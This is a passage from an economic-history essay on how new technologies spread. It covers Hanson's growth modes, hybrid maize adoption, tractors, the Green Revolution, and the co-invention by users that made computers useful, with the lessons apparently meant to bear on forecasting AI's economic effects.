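David's factor of ten looks like a guess, and with no evidence for it, there is little reason to think the American economy would have collapsed without trains. But Fogel's 4.7 per cent covers only part of what railways did. It leaves out passengers, and it cannot show whether railways helped turn a country of farms into one of factories.

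### History as a series of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked for revolutions in the growth of the whole world economy over a much longer period, without asking which machine had caused them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. Hanson suggests that the economy has grown at a roughly constant rate for long periods, which he calls growth modes, and has occasionally switched to a much faster rate.

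In his preferred version there are three modes, and he combines an old one, x, with a new one, y, like this:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

How sudden the change is depends on a. If a is 1, total output is the sum of the two parts of the economy. If a is large, total output stays close to whichever part is bigger, so growth speeds up sharply once the new part overtakes the old. If a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. In Hanson's best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming released workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

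He also tried simply adding up four modes. Both versions give similar doubling times for hunting and farming, but not for industry:

| Mode | Three modes | Four modes added together |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | – | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The 6.3-year figure is the doubling time the economy would reach once the change to industry was complete, and in this version industry becomes the larger part only in 2020.

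Hanson then projected that if the next mode is faster than industry by about the same factor as earlier modes were than their predecessors, the world economy will double about every two weeks. He thought the change likely within a century. He tested the approach on data up to 1900 only. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold increase in his data, but the three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted only a 22-fold increase. The method is worse at predicting dates. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

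Two or three past transitions are a small sample from which to predict another, and the data on them are weak. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, estimated it from population figures that are themselves partly guesses. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". DeLong (1998) also multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods. That adjustment alone accounts for two of the roughly nine doublings that Hanson attributes to industry.

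Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced some of the ancient figures to their source. He was mainly criticizing a different theory, set out by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC appear to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson's farming data come from the same estimates, so the criticism applies to them too.

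Small errors in such figures can greatly change the estimated doubling time. If output doubles every 909 years, it grows about 3.1-fold between AD 1 and 1500. If true output in AD 1 was one and a half times the estimate, the doubling time becomes about 1,400 years. If the estimate was too high by the same factor, the doubling time becomes about 670 years.

Garfinkel found the data at least as consistent with a single change around the Industrial Revolution as with smooth acceleration. He regards Hanson's modes as the neatest alternative to Kremer's theory, but suspects that growth before modern times was too messy for either. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a model with several separate modes should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers, yet it fits the period since 1500 badly. David Roodman, who had built a smooth model, commented on Garfinkel's post that neither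 Garfinkel nor Hanson had specified how large and how random the errors in their models should be, which makes it hard to say which model fits best. But when Roodman fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820, which is mild evidence for a separate jump.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". It seems safe to say that farming societies grew faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies much faster than either. But the exact doubling times are unreliable, and forecasts that depend on the ratios between them are even less reliable.

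### What each test can detect

Growth accounting can show when a technology became important to a whole economy, but only where incomes, investment and prices were recorded, so it cannot be used for the first farmers. It also counts only the gains from the technology's own equipment and falling cost, not what users gain by reorganising their work around it.

Social saving is better for judging whether a country could have managed without a technology. The calculation requires a known price for an older way of doing the same job, so it suits grain transport, because boats could also carry grain. It is much less useful for a service that nobody could buy before.

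Hanson's method needs only a long series for world output, so it can at least be tried on the origins of farming. But it can detect only a change large enough to alter the growth of world output, and it cannot identify the inventions responsible. It is also slow to detect a change, since in his preferred version industry overtakes the older economy about 250 years after Watt's patent.

None of these methods helps much early on, which matters for applying them to AI. An economist with perfect records in 1800 would have found that steam was adding about 0.01 per cent a year to British productivity growth. The economist could not have predicted from that figure the 0.41 per cent a year of 1850–70, which depended on boilers and railways that nobody had yet built.

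## Hybrid maize, tractors and new wheat and rice, 1920 to 1980

Records of twentieth-century American farming are much better than those for England before 1850, because the US Department of Agriculture surveyed farmers every year and published the results by state. Economists have used these records to study why some people adopt a new technology years before others. Their main example is hybrid maize, followed by the tractor. More recently, they have measured the effects of the Green Revolution, in which farmers in poor countries took up new varieties of wheat, rice and other crops from the 1960s.

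### How hybrid maize works

Wind carries maize pollen from plant to plant. Farmers traditionally saved seed from their best ears without knowing which plants had pollinated them. Breeders call such maize open-pollinated. They can instead self-pollinate maize for several generations to produce inbred lines, which are uniform but weak. Crossing two unrelated inbred lines restores vigour, and some of the resulting hybrids yield more than the original maize.

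In 1908 George Shull suggested growing crosses between inbred lines of maize. But the seed formed on weak inbred plants that produced very little of it, so it was too expensive to sell. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed crossing two of these hybrids. The seed then formed on a vigorous hybrid plant, which made the seed affordable. Farmers still had to buy new seed every year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less.

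Hybrids covered about 0.1 per cent of American maize land in 1933 and 96 per cent in 1960, according to *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch, 2011).

### Griliches's curve

The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to explain why this change came so much earlier in some states than in others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the records of 31 states:

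P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

P(t) is the share of a state's maize land under hybrids in year t, counting from 1940. K is the ceiling, the share at which the state eventually settles. The speed of the change depends on b, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. The curve has an S shape because growth depends on both the share already reached and the distance left to the ceiling:

dP/dt = bP(K − P)/K

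P is small at the start and K − P is small at the end, so growth is fastest halfway to the ceiling.

The number a has no obvious meaning by itself, so Griliches reported the date at which a state reached 10 per cent of its ceiling. He called this date the origin. The curve passes that point when a + bt is about −2.2, so a equals −2.2 minus b times the origin. His figures for Iowa and Alabama give these curves:

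| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, in years from 1940 | −4.34 | 7.84 |
| Speed, b | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Ceiling, K | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| a, calculated from the above | 2.23 | −6.20 |
| Share under hybrids in 1935 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1938 | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 1940 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 1948 | nearly 100% | 9% |
| 1956 | nearly 100% | 70% |

For Iowa in 1938, for example, t is −2, so a + bt is 2.23 − 2.04 = 0.19, and P is 1/(1 + exp(−0.19)), or 0.55. Iowa's recorded shares were 6 per cent in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940, very close to the curve. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, or a little over four years in Iowa and almost nine in Alabama.

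Some of this good fit may come from how officials made the estimates. Griliches summarises their instructions as "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." He read their correspondence and concluded that the effect was small, since the published figures still fluctuated from year to year. He also treated the curve only as a convenient summary, which reduced a long table to three numbers so that he could look for the causes of each.

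### A method of inventing

Alabama's origin is 12 years later than Iowa's. For most of that time, Alabama's farmers had no good hybrids to plant. Griliches called hybrid maize "an invention of a method of inventing", because breeders had to use the method again in each region to produce a hybrid that would do well there. A hybrid has to suit the length of the growing season, which depends largely on latitude, so hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south. In the Southeast, breeders also had to deal with different insects and diseases, and the experiment stations there produced little of importance until the mid-1940s.

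Griliches argued that seed companies went first where they expected the most profit. Jones had worked in Connecticut, but companies began breeding hybrids for sale in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern region around Iowa where farmers grew the most maize, and reached thinly planted areas later. This pattern is hard to distinguish from simple spread outwards from Iowa, because maize becomes scarcer with distance from there. Across 132 districts, the correlation between the density of maize growing and the date of origin was −0.55. It rose to −0.82 when he grouped districts by their year of origin, but averaging inflates the correlation by removing much of the local variation. Better evidence comes from a district in south-eastern Pennsylvania that grew more maize than its neighbours and reached 10 per cent before any of them.

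Once good seed was on sale, farmers' profits mattered more. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, assumed that hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than open-pollinated maize everywhere. A gain of 20 per cent is worth 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 4 bushels on land that yields 20. Farmers with more to gain should notice the difference sooner and switch faster. The yield before hybrids and the average area of maize per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation among states in the speed of adoption. Both measures also helped explain the ceilings on adoption, since some farmers on the poorest land would never recover the cost of the seed.

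Sociologists had used education, personality and social standing to explain which farmers adopted hybrid maize first. Griliches accepted that these factors might matter for individuals but thought they largely cancelled out across whole regions. He conceded that his data could seldom separate the effect of poor maize land from that of poverty, because in the United States the two usually occurred together. The western edge of the Corn Belt was an exception. Farmers there had poor maize land and adopted slowly, but they were not especially poor.

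### Drought and promotion

Richard Sutch, an economic historian, disputes that hybrids were profitable when farmers first bought them. From the 1920s, volunteer farmers in Iowa planted hybrids and open-pollinated maize in adjacent fields for the state's experiment station. Between 1926 and 1933 the hybrids yielded 9.3 per cent more on average, not 15 to 20 per cent. The gain was less than four bushels an acre for a typical Iowa farmer and perhaps six for a very good one.

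Sutch then compares the gain with the cost. A bushel of hybrid seed cost about $6 during the Depression and planted three acres, so the seed cost $2 an acre. Maize sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed more than six extra bushels an acre to break even. In the earlier *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption*, Sutch (2008) put the figure at nine bushels, assuming that a bushel of seed planted only two acres.

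Sutch gives two reasons why farmers bought the seed anyway. One is promotion. Henry A. Wallace founded the leading hybrid seed company in 1926 and became US Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. In 1936 his department devoted its yearbook to plant and animal breeding, with a headline advertising gains of up to 35 per cent from hybrids. Members of Congress handed the yearbook out to farmers. The other is the drought of 1936. A seed company president recalled that in many parts of Iowa hybrids yielded about twice as much as other maize that year. Sales rose, and the companies spent part of the revenue on breeding better hybrids.

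The extra yield needed to break even depends heavily on the price of maize. At 80 cents a bushel, roughly the price in the late 1920s, seed at $6 would have paid for itself with 2.5 extra bushels. Many early users paid nothing in advance. Wallace's company gave some farmers enough seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. These farmers gained whenever hybrids yielded more, so trying hybrids could be profitable even if buying the seed at full price was not.

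Sutch's own statistics suggest that the drought had a fairly small effect. He compared 44 Corn Belt districts by normal yield and by how much of it they lost in 1936. He estimated that losing half its normal yield led a district to plant hybrids on 40 per cent of its maize land about nine months sooner, while an extra ten bushels an acre in normal years led it to do so more than two and a half years sooner. These results fit Griliches's explanation much better than Sutch's argument that the drought was decisive.

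Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, looked for hybrid maize's drought advantage in other states, using unpublished records from Griliches's papers. In the Iowa trials, extreme drought raised the yield of hybrids relative to open-pollinated maize by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. They found no such advantage elsewhere. But their records from other states begin in 1937, so the records don't cover what farmers there saw in 1936.

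Drought and promotion probably sped up the switch to hybrids in and around Iowa, but they can't explain why Alabama was 12 years behind. Local breeding and the size of the market explain that delay much better. Griliches's weakest assumption was that the advantage of hybrids stayed constant. In the Iowa trials it rose from 9 per cent in 1926–33 to 16 per cent in 1937–39, so later buyers got a better product.

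Hybrids also get too much credit for later harvests. American maize yields rose from about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 to 135 in 2000–02. Sutch points out that yields of wheat, cotton, oats and potatoes began to climb at about the same time, although farmers did not grow hybrids of those crops. Cheap synthetic fertiliser was the change common to all five crops. Breeders developed maize that could use more fertiliser and stand closer together, but closer rows left no room for a horse. Corn Belt farmers planted 9 per cent of their maize with tractors in 1939 and 44 per cent in 1946. Hybrids, fertiliser and tractors each made the others more useful, so the gain cannot sensibly be divided among them.

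### Why the tractor took fifty years

Tractors spread much more slowly than hybrids did in Iowa. In round numbers, American farms had:

| Year | Tractors | Horses and mules |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,000 | 24 million |
| 1920 | 250,000 | 26 million |
| 1930 | 900,000 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 1.6 million | 14 million |
| 1950 | 3.4 million | 8 million |
| 1960 | 4.7 million | 3 million |

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) shows that a model in which farmers switch to tractors as soon as it pays can reproduce their slow spread. The model includes none of the obstacles that economists often blame for such delays, such as ignorance or a shortage of credit. Switching didn't pay for a long time because early tractors were poor and, more importantly, because labour was cheap. Farming with horses takes more hours of labour, so it becomes relatively expensive only when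 wages rise.

Suppose ploughing a field with horses costs $5 for the animals and takes 20 hours, while a tractor costs $15 and takes 5 hours. At a wage of 50 cents an hour, horses cost $15 in total and the tractor $17.50. At a dollar an hour, horses cost $25 and the tractor $20, so the farmer switches even though the tractor hasn't improved. An improved tractor that costs $10 would be cheaper than horses even at 50 cents an hour.

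Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, puts more weight on what early tractors could do. Manufacturers first designed them for ploughing and for harvesting grain. Their wheels were a fixed distance apart and would crush maize or any other crop that needed weeding between the rows, so a maize grower could not replace all his horses with a tractor, however cheap it was. By the 1930s manufacturers had developed a general-purpose tractor that could work between rows. Gross distinguishes scale, the number of users, from scope, the number of jobs a technology can do. Tractors spread quickly in the few jobs that suited them, but spread widely only after engineers had made them more versatile.

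*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) focuses on how farm size and tractor adoption affected each other. A tractor costs about the same whether it works on 50 acres or 500. If owning one costs $300 a year and saves $3 an acre, it pays only on farms of more than 100 acres. A tractor also lets a farmer work more land, so large farms may be a result of tractor adoption as well as a cause. Olmstead and Rhode estimated both effects together and found that both were positive. Rural markets and institutions also had to adjust before tractors could spread.

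A shortage of money is a less convincing explanation for the whole delay in adopting tractors. Griliches noted in 1957 that tractor numbers had grown remarkably smoothly, and that even the Depression years of 1932–34 disturbed the trend only slightly. If a lack of credit and income had been the main obstacle, those years should have brought a much larger setback.

The table also makes the change look slower than it was. A farmer who owned a healthy team of horses had little reason to get rid of it. If horses work for 15 years and every farmer stopped replacing them, two-thirds would remain after five years. When Olmstead and Rhode allowed for this kind of replacement, they found that farmers had moved to tractors much faster than historians had thought. Many farmers owned both horses and tractors for years. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, an earlier version of their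 study, attributes this largely to the technical limits of early tractors.

These three explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest, since improvements in the tractor are important to all of them. The success of Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that the change could have been slow even if farmers were well informed and had enough credit, though some may have lacked both. Gross's account best explains why maize growers were so late. Yet most maize planting still relied on horses in 1939, after the general-purpose tractor had appeared, and the big increase in tractor use came during the war, when farm workers were scarce. This suggests that versatile tractors were necessary, but higher wages led many farmers to buy them.

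### New wheat and rice

Heavily fertilised wheat and rice grow large heads of grain, which tend to make tall plants fall over. In the 1950s and 1960s breeders crossed tall varieties with short-stemmed ones from Asia, whose stalks could hold the extra weight. Farmers who planted the new varieties could use much more fertiliser without losing the crop.

It is hard to measure how much the new varieties raised harvests and incomes, because countries that adopted them quickly may also have had better roads, irrigation or governments, and might have grown quickly anyway. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) therefore use two things that individual countries had little control over, which are when breeders produced high-yielding varieties of each crop and which crops suited the local climate. A country with good wheat land could benefit early, while one mostly suited to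 another crop had to wait for breeders to improve that crop.

The study uses a method called differences-in-differences, which compares the change over time in countries that stood to gain early with the change over the same years in countries that did not. If yields rose by 50 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, for example, the estimated effect of the new varieties would be 30 percentage points. An earlier version of the study covered ten major crops and 84 countries.

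Gollin and colleagues estimate that high-yielding varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and that farmers made further gains by moving land, labour and other inputs to where they had become more productive. They also estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010. The total loss over 45 years would have been $83 trillion, about a year of world output.

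The Green Revolution's higher yields slowed population growth, whereas more food had led to more people when farming first began. A ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010. In the earlier version of the paper, Gollin's team found that the new varieties reduced both births and deaths, so births must have fallen by more for the population to end up smaller than it would have been otherwise.

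The figure for yields is easier to believe than those for income. The method assumes that the two groups of countries would have followed similar paths without the new varieties. That is plausible for yields, which depend directly on seed, but many other things affect national income. Some countries with good rice land also industrialised quickly, and the method could count part of that growth as an effect of the new rice. The earlier version estimated that raising the share of land under new varieties by 10 percentage points raised income per person by about 15 per cent. At that rate, a rise of 50 points would double a country's income, which seems too much to attribute to seed alone.

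As with hybrid maize, the first successful rice and wheat varieties did not suit everyone. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released a short rice called IR8 in 1966. It yielded very well, but insects and diseases attacked it and many people disliked its grain. Breeders crossed it with other varieties, and in 1976 the institute released IR36, which ripened sooner and resisted several pests. In India, consumers disliked the red grain of some of the first Mexican wheats, so Indian breeders selected lines with amber grain that also suited local conditions. This work resembles the co-invention that organisations later needed to make computers useful, except that public breeders did much of it for the farmers.

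### How much invention came later

Most of the yield gain from hybrid maize came after farmers had switched to it. In 1989 and 1990 researchers in Iowa grew 41 hybrids introduced between 1934 and 1989 side by side. Sutch reports that yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of introduction, or about 64 bushels over the whole period. Hybrids covered nearly all of Iowa's maize land by 1943, so only about 10 of the 64 bushels came while farmers were switching. The rest came as they replaced old hybrids with new ones. The trial may exaggerate the gain, because breeders had designed the later hybrids for modern fertiliser and close planting. But even half the measured gain would be far more than the four to six bushels an acre that the first buyers could expect.

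The most important later invention in tractors, a machine that could replace horses in nearly every job, came midway through their adoption. American farms had less than a fifth as many tractors in 1930 as in 1960, so most of the growth came after manufacturers had begun to make those machines. A curve of tractor numbers for the whole period combines 1915 and 1955 tractors as if they were the same product, although a maize grower could have done little with a 1915 tractor.

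The evidence for wheat and rice doesn't allow such a clear division. Gollin and colleagues measure the effect of all the high-yielding varieties that farmers were using up to 2010, so their 44 per cent includes decades of later breeding as well as the first short wheat and rice. Adoption depended at least partly on the local breeding, because many farmers would not have grown varieties that failed in their fields or that people didn't want to eat.

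## What users added to the computer, 1945 to 2000

The computer's purpose changed, whereas wheat and maize remained food and fodder even as breeders greatly improved them. ENIAC, an American machine announced in 1946, filled about 2,000 square feet, had room for 200 decimal digits in its writable memory, and did calculations mostly for military and atomic projects. By 2000 people used computers to pay staff, plan budgets, play games and shop. In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh contrasts this with the car, which still carried a few people along a road in 2020, as it had in 1920, though its top speed had roughly doubled.

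The historian Michael Mahoney argued that the computer has several histories. Scientists, accountants and soldiers each adapted the machine to work they had been doing before it existed. Mahoney concluded that these groups "created different computers or (if we may make the singular plural) computings" (quoted in Haigh, 2018, *Finding a Story for the History of Computing*).

Haigh and Paul Ceruzzi built *A New History of Modern Computing* around this idea. In most chapters, the computer "becomes" something new because a particular group of users needed it to. In their 2018 plan, the chapters on scientific calculation, office data processing and real-time control all began in 1951 and ran into the mid-1970s. The dates overlap because new uses rarely replaced old ones. The uses also affected each other. Smartphones, for example, now have virtual memory and parallel processing, which engineers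 developed for exotic supercomputers and mainframes.

### The first business computers

Large offices already had machines for routine paperwork. Each punched card held one record, such as an employee's pay details, as a pattern of holes. Separate machines sorted the cards, added up the figures and printed the results, and operators carried stacks of cards from one machine to the next.

In 1954 General Electric (GE) began running a payroll on a Univac in Louisville, Kentucky, the first computer that an American company had installed mainly for administration. GE claimed in the *Harvard Business Review* that such a machine could pay for itself by handling the payroll of 5,000 employees in two hours a day. *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator* (Haigh, 2001) reports that GE's payroll program had 80,000 instructions and took 36 hours to run. The company eventually had three clerks sort the printed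 paychecks by hand, because sorting them on the computer wasted hours of machine time.

Other companies did little better. A typical large installation cost about $2 million. A Harvard researcher estimated in 1955 that at most a dozen computers were doing business administration, with only two or three of them in full operation. Planners had assumed that automation could cut most of an office's clerical jobs, but later studies estimated that it could cut between zero and 25 per cent.

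The hardware was partly to blame. GE's first scientific computer was switched on for 6,600 hours in 1955 and lost about 1,400 of them to maintenance. But companies had also badly underestimated the work they would have to do themselves. A clerk who found a date missing from a form could ask a colleague, but programmers had to write an instruction for every such exception. Memories were so small that they also had to split a payroll into dozens of separate runs. Someone had to type every existing record onto cards, and one insurance company spent $12 million preparing its files. At most installations, the keypunch operators who did this typing outnumbered all other computer staff combined.

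The inventions behind these machines were fast electronic circuits, magnetic tape and programs stored in memory. Users wrote the programs, converted their files and created a new kind of department with its own jobs and career ladder. The flowchart, which office managers had used decades earlier to chart the path of forms from desk to desk, became the standard way to plan a program.

Most companies then used the computer for jobs that punched-card machines already did, mainly payroll, stock control and sales statistics. Haigh concludes that the computer produced the same results faster, but almost certainly at higher cost.

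### The IBM 1401 and routine office work

Most offices kept their punched-card machines through the 1950s mainly because of cost. According to ibm-1401.info's *Origins of Architecture and Design of the IBM 1401*, the cheapest version of the IBM 650, then the company's least expensive computer, rented for $3,250 a month. For the same money, an office could rent two accounting machines, two sorters, a multiplying punch, half a dozen keypunches and verifiers, and several other machines.

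IBM announced the 1401 in October 1959. Campbell-Kelly, Aspray and colleagues trace it to the need for a transistor-based successor to the 650, which used vacuum tubes. Rent started at $2,500 a month, about the same as for three accounting machines and a calculator, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 1401 Fact Sheet*. IBM received more than 5,200 orders in the first five weeks, more than it had expected over the machine's whole life. By 1965 the 1401 and its close relatives made up half of the world's computers.

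Invention matters more in this case than in GE's. A large 1401 system had about 10,000 transistors, and the Computer History Museum also credits the machine's success to its fast, reliable card reader and its printer, which could print 600 lines a minute. Users had less to work out than the pioneers of 1954, because thousands of offices already had their records on cards that the 1401 could read, and procedures for processing them. Retailers used it to control stock, and payroll offices could now automate the whole job, including printing cheques.

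So the 1401 succeeded largely because it was a cheaper and better way to do something users had been learning to do since the 1930s, when punched cards became common in company offices. Most of the co-invention took place before the machine existed.

### The spreadsheet

Staff outside the computer department gained less from these systems. A manager who wanted to know which salespeople accounted for a fall in sales had to ask a specialist to write a program, and might wait a long time for it.

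The spreadsheet let people do some of this work themselves. Dan Bricklin, a business student, and Bob Frankston, a programmer, released VisiCalc in 1979 for the Apple II, a personal computer on sale since 1977. A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a number, some text or a formula that refers to other cells. Suppose a budget lists wages and other costs for each month of a year. If the wage rate changes, someone with a calculator has to redo 12 wage bills, 12 monthly totals and the total for the year. In a spreadsheet, the user changes the wage rate and the program recalculates all these figures.

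This needed the microprocessor, cheap memory chips and a screen, as well as VisiCalc itself. Users supplied the budgets, loan tables and sales forecasts. Bresnahan and Greenstein count making a spreadsheet as programming, which would mean millions of office workers became programmers without thinking of themselves as such. They could start without anyone's permission, because one person's budget table didn't require the rest of the company to change its procedures.

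Personal computers spread widely through business in the 1980s, but large organisations still kept their central records on mainframes. This limited the spreadsheet's usefulness, because users often had to copy figures into it from a printout.

### Why those with most to gain moved last

Client-server computing, in which desktop computers share the work with servers that hold the central records, promised to join the two. To find out who adopted it, Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American computer sites, all of which had a mainframe in 1989, through yearly surveys to 1994. This was close to 60 per cent of the country's large computer users. They dated the start of each site's move by when it added workstations or other small computers that could act as servers, and the end by when it removed its last mainframe:

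| Year | Sites that started | Sites that finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2,490 | 0 |
| 1990 | 1,702 | 236 |
| 1991 | 995 | 325 |
| 1992 | 779 | 359 |
| 1993 | 774 | 516 |
| 1994 | 775 | 421 |
| Total | 7,515 | 1,857 |

About 60 per cent of the sites had started by the end of 1994, but only 15 per cent had finished. The true shares may be a little higher, because 2,549 sites dropped out of the surveys. With a stricter definition of a server, only 42 per cent had started.

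Bresnahan and Greenstein proposed that the most complicated sites would be the last to move off the mainframe, because they had the most to redesign. Many technologists had expected these sites to move first, because their staff were the unhappiest with the mainframe and the sites therefore had the most to gain. Bresnahan and Greenstein judged how complicated a site was from the software it reported using in 1989.

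The results supported their proposal. Sites that mainly did scientific calculations moved early, because few other people's jobs depended on how those programs worked. A site where a quarter of the software was scientific bought its first server about 13 per cent sooner than the baseline. Banks, insurers and state and local governments were among the last both to start and to finish. Software that a site had written for itself made almost no difference at sites with simple systems, but at sites with complicated ones, an extra 25 percentage points in its share lengthened the wait for a first server by 10 to 15 per cent.

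A made-up example shows why waiting could be sensible. Suppose that client-server computing would save a bank $3 million a year and an engineering office $200,000. The engineers can move their programs for $100,000 and get their money back in six months. The bank would have to spend $15 million to rewrite its programs, retrain its branch staff, and run the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one. If better tools will cut that cost to $7 million in two years, waiting loses the bank $6 million in yearly savings but makes the move $8 million cheaper. The bank therefore moves after the engineers, although its yearly gain is 15 times as large.

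This order of adoption also slowed learning. Early users could have worked out methods for others to copy, but an engineering office's experience was of little use to a bank. Bresnahan told Stanford News that making aeroplanes has more in common with making bicycles than Wal-Mart has with Stanford.

Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested two popular explanations: that IBM and other mainframe makers had locked in their customers, and that computer departments were resisting change to protect their own position. Sites with close ties to a mainframe maker started later, as did complicated sites with a lot of in-house software, but neither group clearly finished later. This is evidence against permanent lock-in or successful resistance, though it is weaker than the evidence on starting because so few sites had finished by 1994.

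A more serious problem is that nobody measured how much each site stood to gain. The conclusion that the slowest sites had the most to gain is based on how heavily they depended on computers. Mainframes were still more reliable for large, complicated jobs, and some banks may have kept them for that reason. The study provides strong evidence that complicated organisations moved slowly, but weaker evidence that they missed large gains by waiting.

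### The web

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to help physicists share documents. The Web became public in 1991, and in 1993 the Mosaic browser made it easy to use on ordinary personal computers. Matthew Gray, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted 130 websites in June 1993 and about 23,500 two years later.

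The new inventions behind the web were fairly small. Berners-Lee needed a way to address pages, a format for writing them and rules for sending them. The rest already existed, including personal computers and the internet, which had grown out of a government-funded research network called ARPANET. Haigh points out that the academics who used ARPANET didn't need a built-in way to charge for things, so the internet had none. This helps explain why so many web publishers later relied on advertising.

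Berners-Lee had designed the web for publishing fixed pages, but businesses then connected the pages to programs and databases, so that a page could show what was in stock or take an order. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995. The browser gradually became a way to run software on a distant computer, much as people had done in the 1960s from terminals connected to a shared machine. A company could open a simple website without changing how it worked, but to sell through one it had to reorganise its stock, payments and deliveries.

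In these last cases, the inventors began as users with a problem of their own. Bricklin wanted a better way to do business calculations, and Berners-Lee wanted to share documents with colleagues.

### What cheaper hardware explains

None of these uses would have been affordable with the electronics of 1946. ENIAC needed a module with 28 vacuum tubes to store one decimal digit. A spreadsheet with 240 four-digit numbers would have needed 960 modules for the numbers alone. Giving every office worker a computer became possible only with transistors and, later, integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

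Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports that the price of computer investment in the United States fell by more than 17 per cent a year between 1975 and 1996. At that rate, computing power that cost $500,000 in 1975 would have cost about $10,000 in 1996. No user found a way to put a computer on every desk in 1960, which suggests that users don't deserve most of the credit.

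Haigh accepts much of this. He calls the decades of falling costs exceptional and stresses how much money and labour they took. Some of that money came from American missile and space programmes, whose unusual needs led them to buy integrated circuits when few others would. Their purchases helped start the market for the circuits. Users therefore contributed something to the hardware, though military engineers contributed more than payroll clerks.

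Cheap hardware can't explain why some organisations moved to client-server computing years before others that could buy the same machines at the same prices. Bresnahan and Greenstein note that hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a central computing department's budget. If it takes a quarter and its price halves, total costs fall by only an eighth. Prices largely determined when a use became possible, and they were decisive for the 1401 because its users already had their procedures in place. For client-server computing, the work of reorganising did more than price to determine who adopted it and when.

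### Rupture talk

Many people at the time expected a much faster change. In his column *We Have Never Been Digital*, in Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls such predictions "rupture talk", a term from the historian Gabrielle Hecht, who used it to describe French enthusiasm for nuclear technology in the 1950s. Rupture talk is the claim that a technology is powerful enough to free society from its past. If that were true, we could learn nothing about the new technology from earlier ones, so people who make the claim also dismiss in advance any argument from history that the change may be slow or uneven.

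Haigh gives three main examples from computing. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, an insurance expert, wrote *Giant Brains*, the first popular book on electronic computers. In 1953 W. B. Worthington, a specialist in office systems at Hughes Aircraft, predicted that the changes ahead would go "far beyond those effected by printing". In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the head of a media laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Being Digital*. Haigh judges only some of Negroponte's predictions, but enough time has passed to judge others too. "Late" here means a prediction took decades to come true.

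| Prediction | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley: machines will take dictation and translate | Late | Both became reliable enough for everyday use only in the 2010s |
| Berkeley: lawnmowers will work by themselves | Late | Robot mowers went on sale in the 1990s |
| Berkeley: all pages of all books will be available by machine | Late, and incomplete | Scanning has covered millions of books, but copyright restricts access to many |
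| Worthington: offices will have "push-button administration" | Late, and incomplete | Computers took over routine jobs such as payroll, but offices still needed clerks |
| Worthington: the first firm in each industry to computerise will run rings around its rivals | Wrong | Firms that waited until about 1960 seem to have suffered little |
| Negroponte: telephones will screen calls | Right | Mobile phones do this |
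| Negroponte: media will become personalised | Right, but too cautious | Streaming and social media changed the industry more than he expected |
| Negroponte: cuff links will communicate by satellite | Wrong | Small wearable devices mostly use short-range radio |
| Negroponte: within 20 years, windows may show a view from thousands of miles away | Wrong | Windows still show what is outside |

Berkeley predicted fairly well what machines would eventually be able to do, though some of it took more than sixty years, while Worthington predicted poorly how quickly companies would benefit. Nine predictions, most of them chosen by a sceptical historian, are too few to establish a rule. But slow co-invention would produce such a difference, because a machine's abilities depend mainly on its designers, while its effect on a company depends on everyone who has to change how they work.

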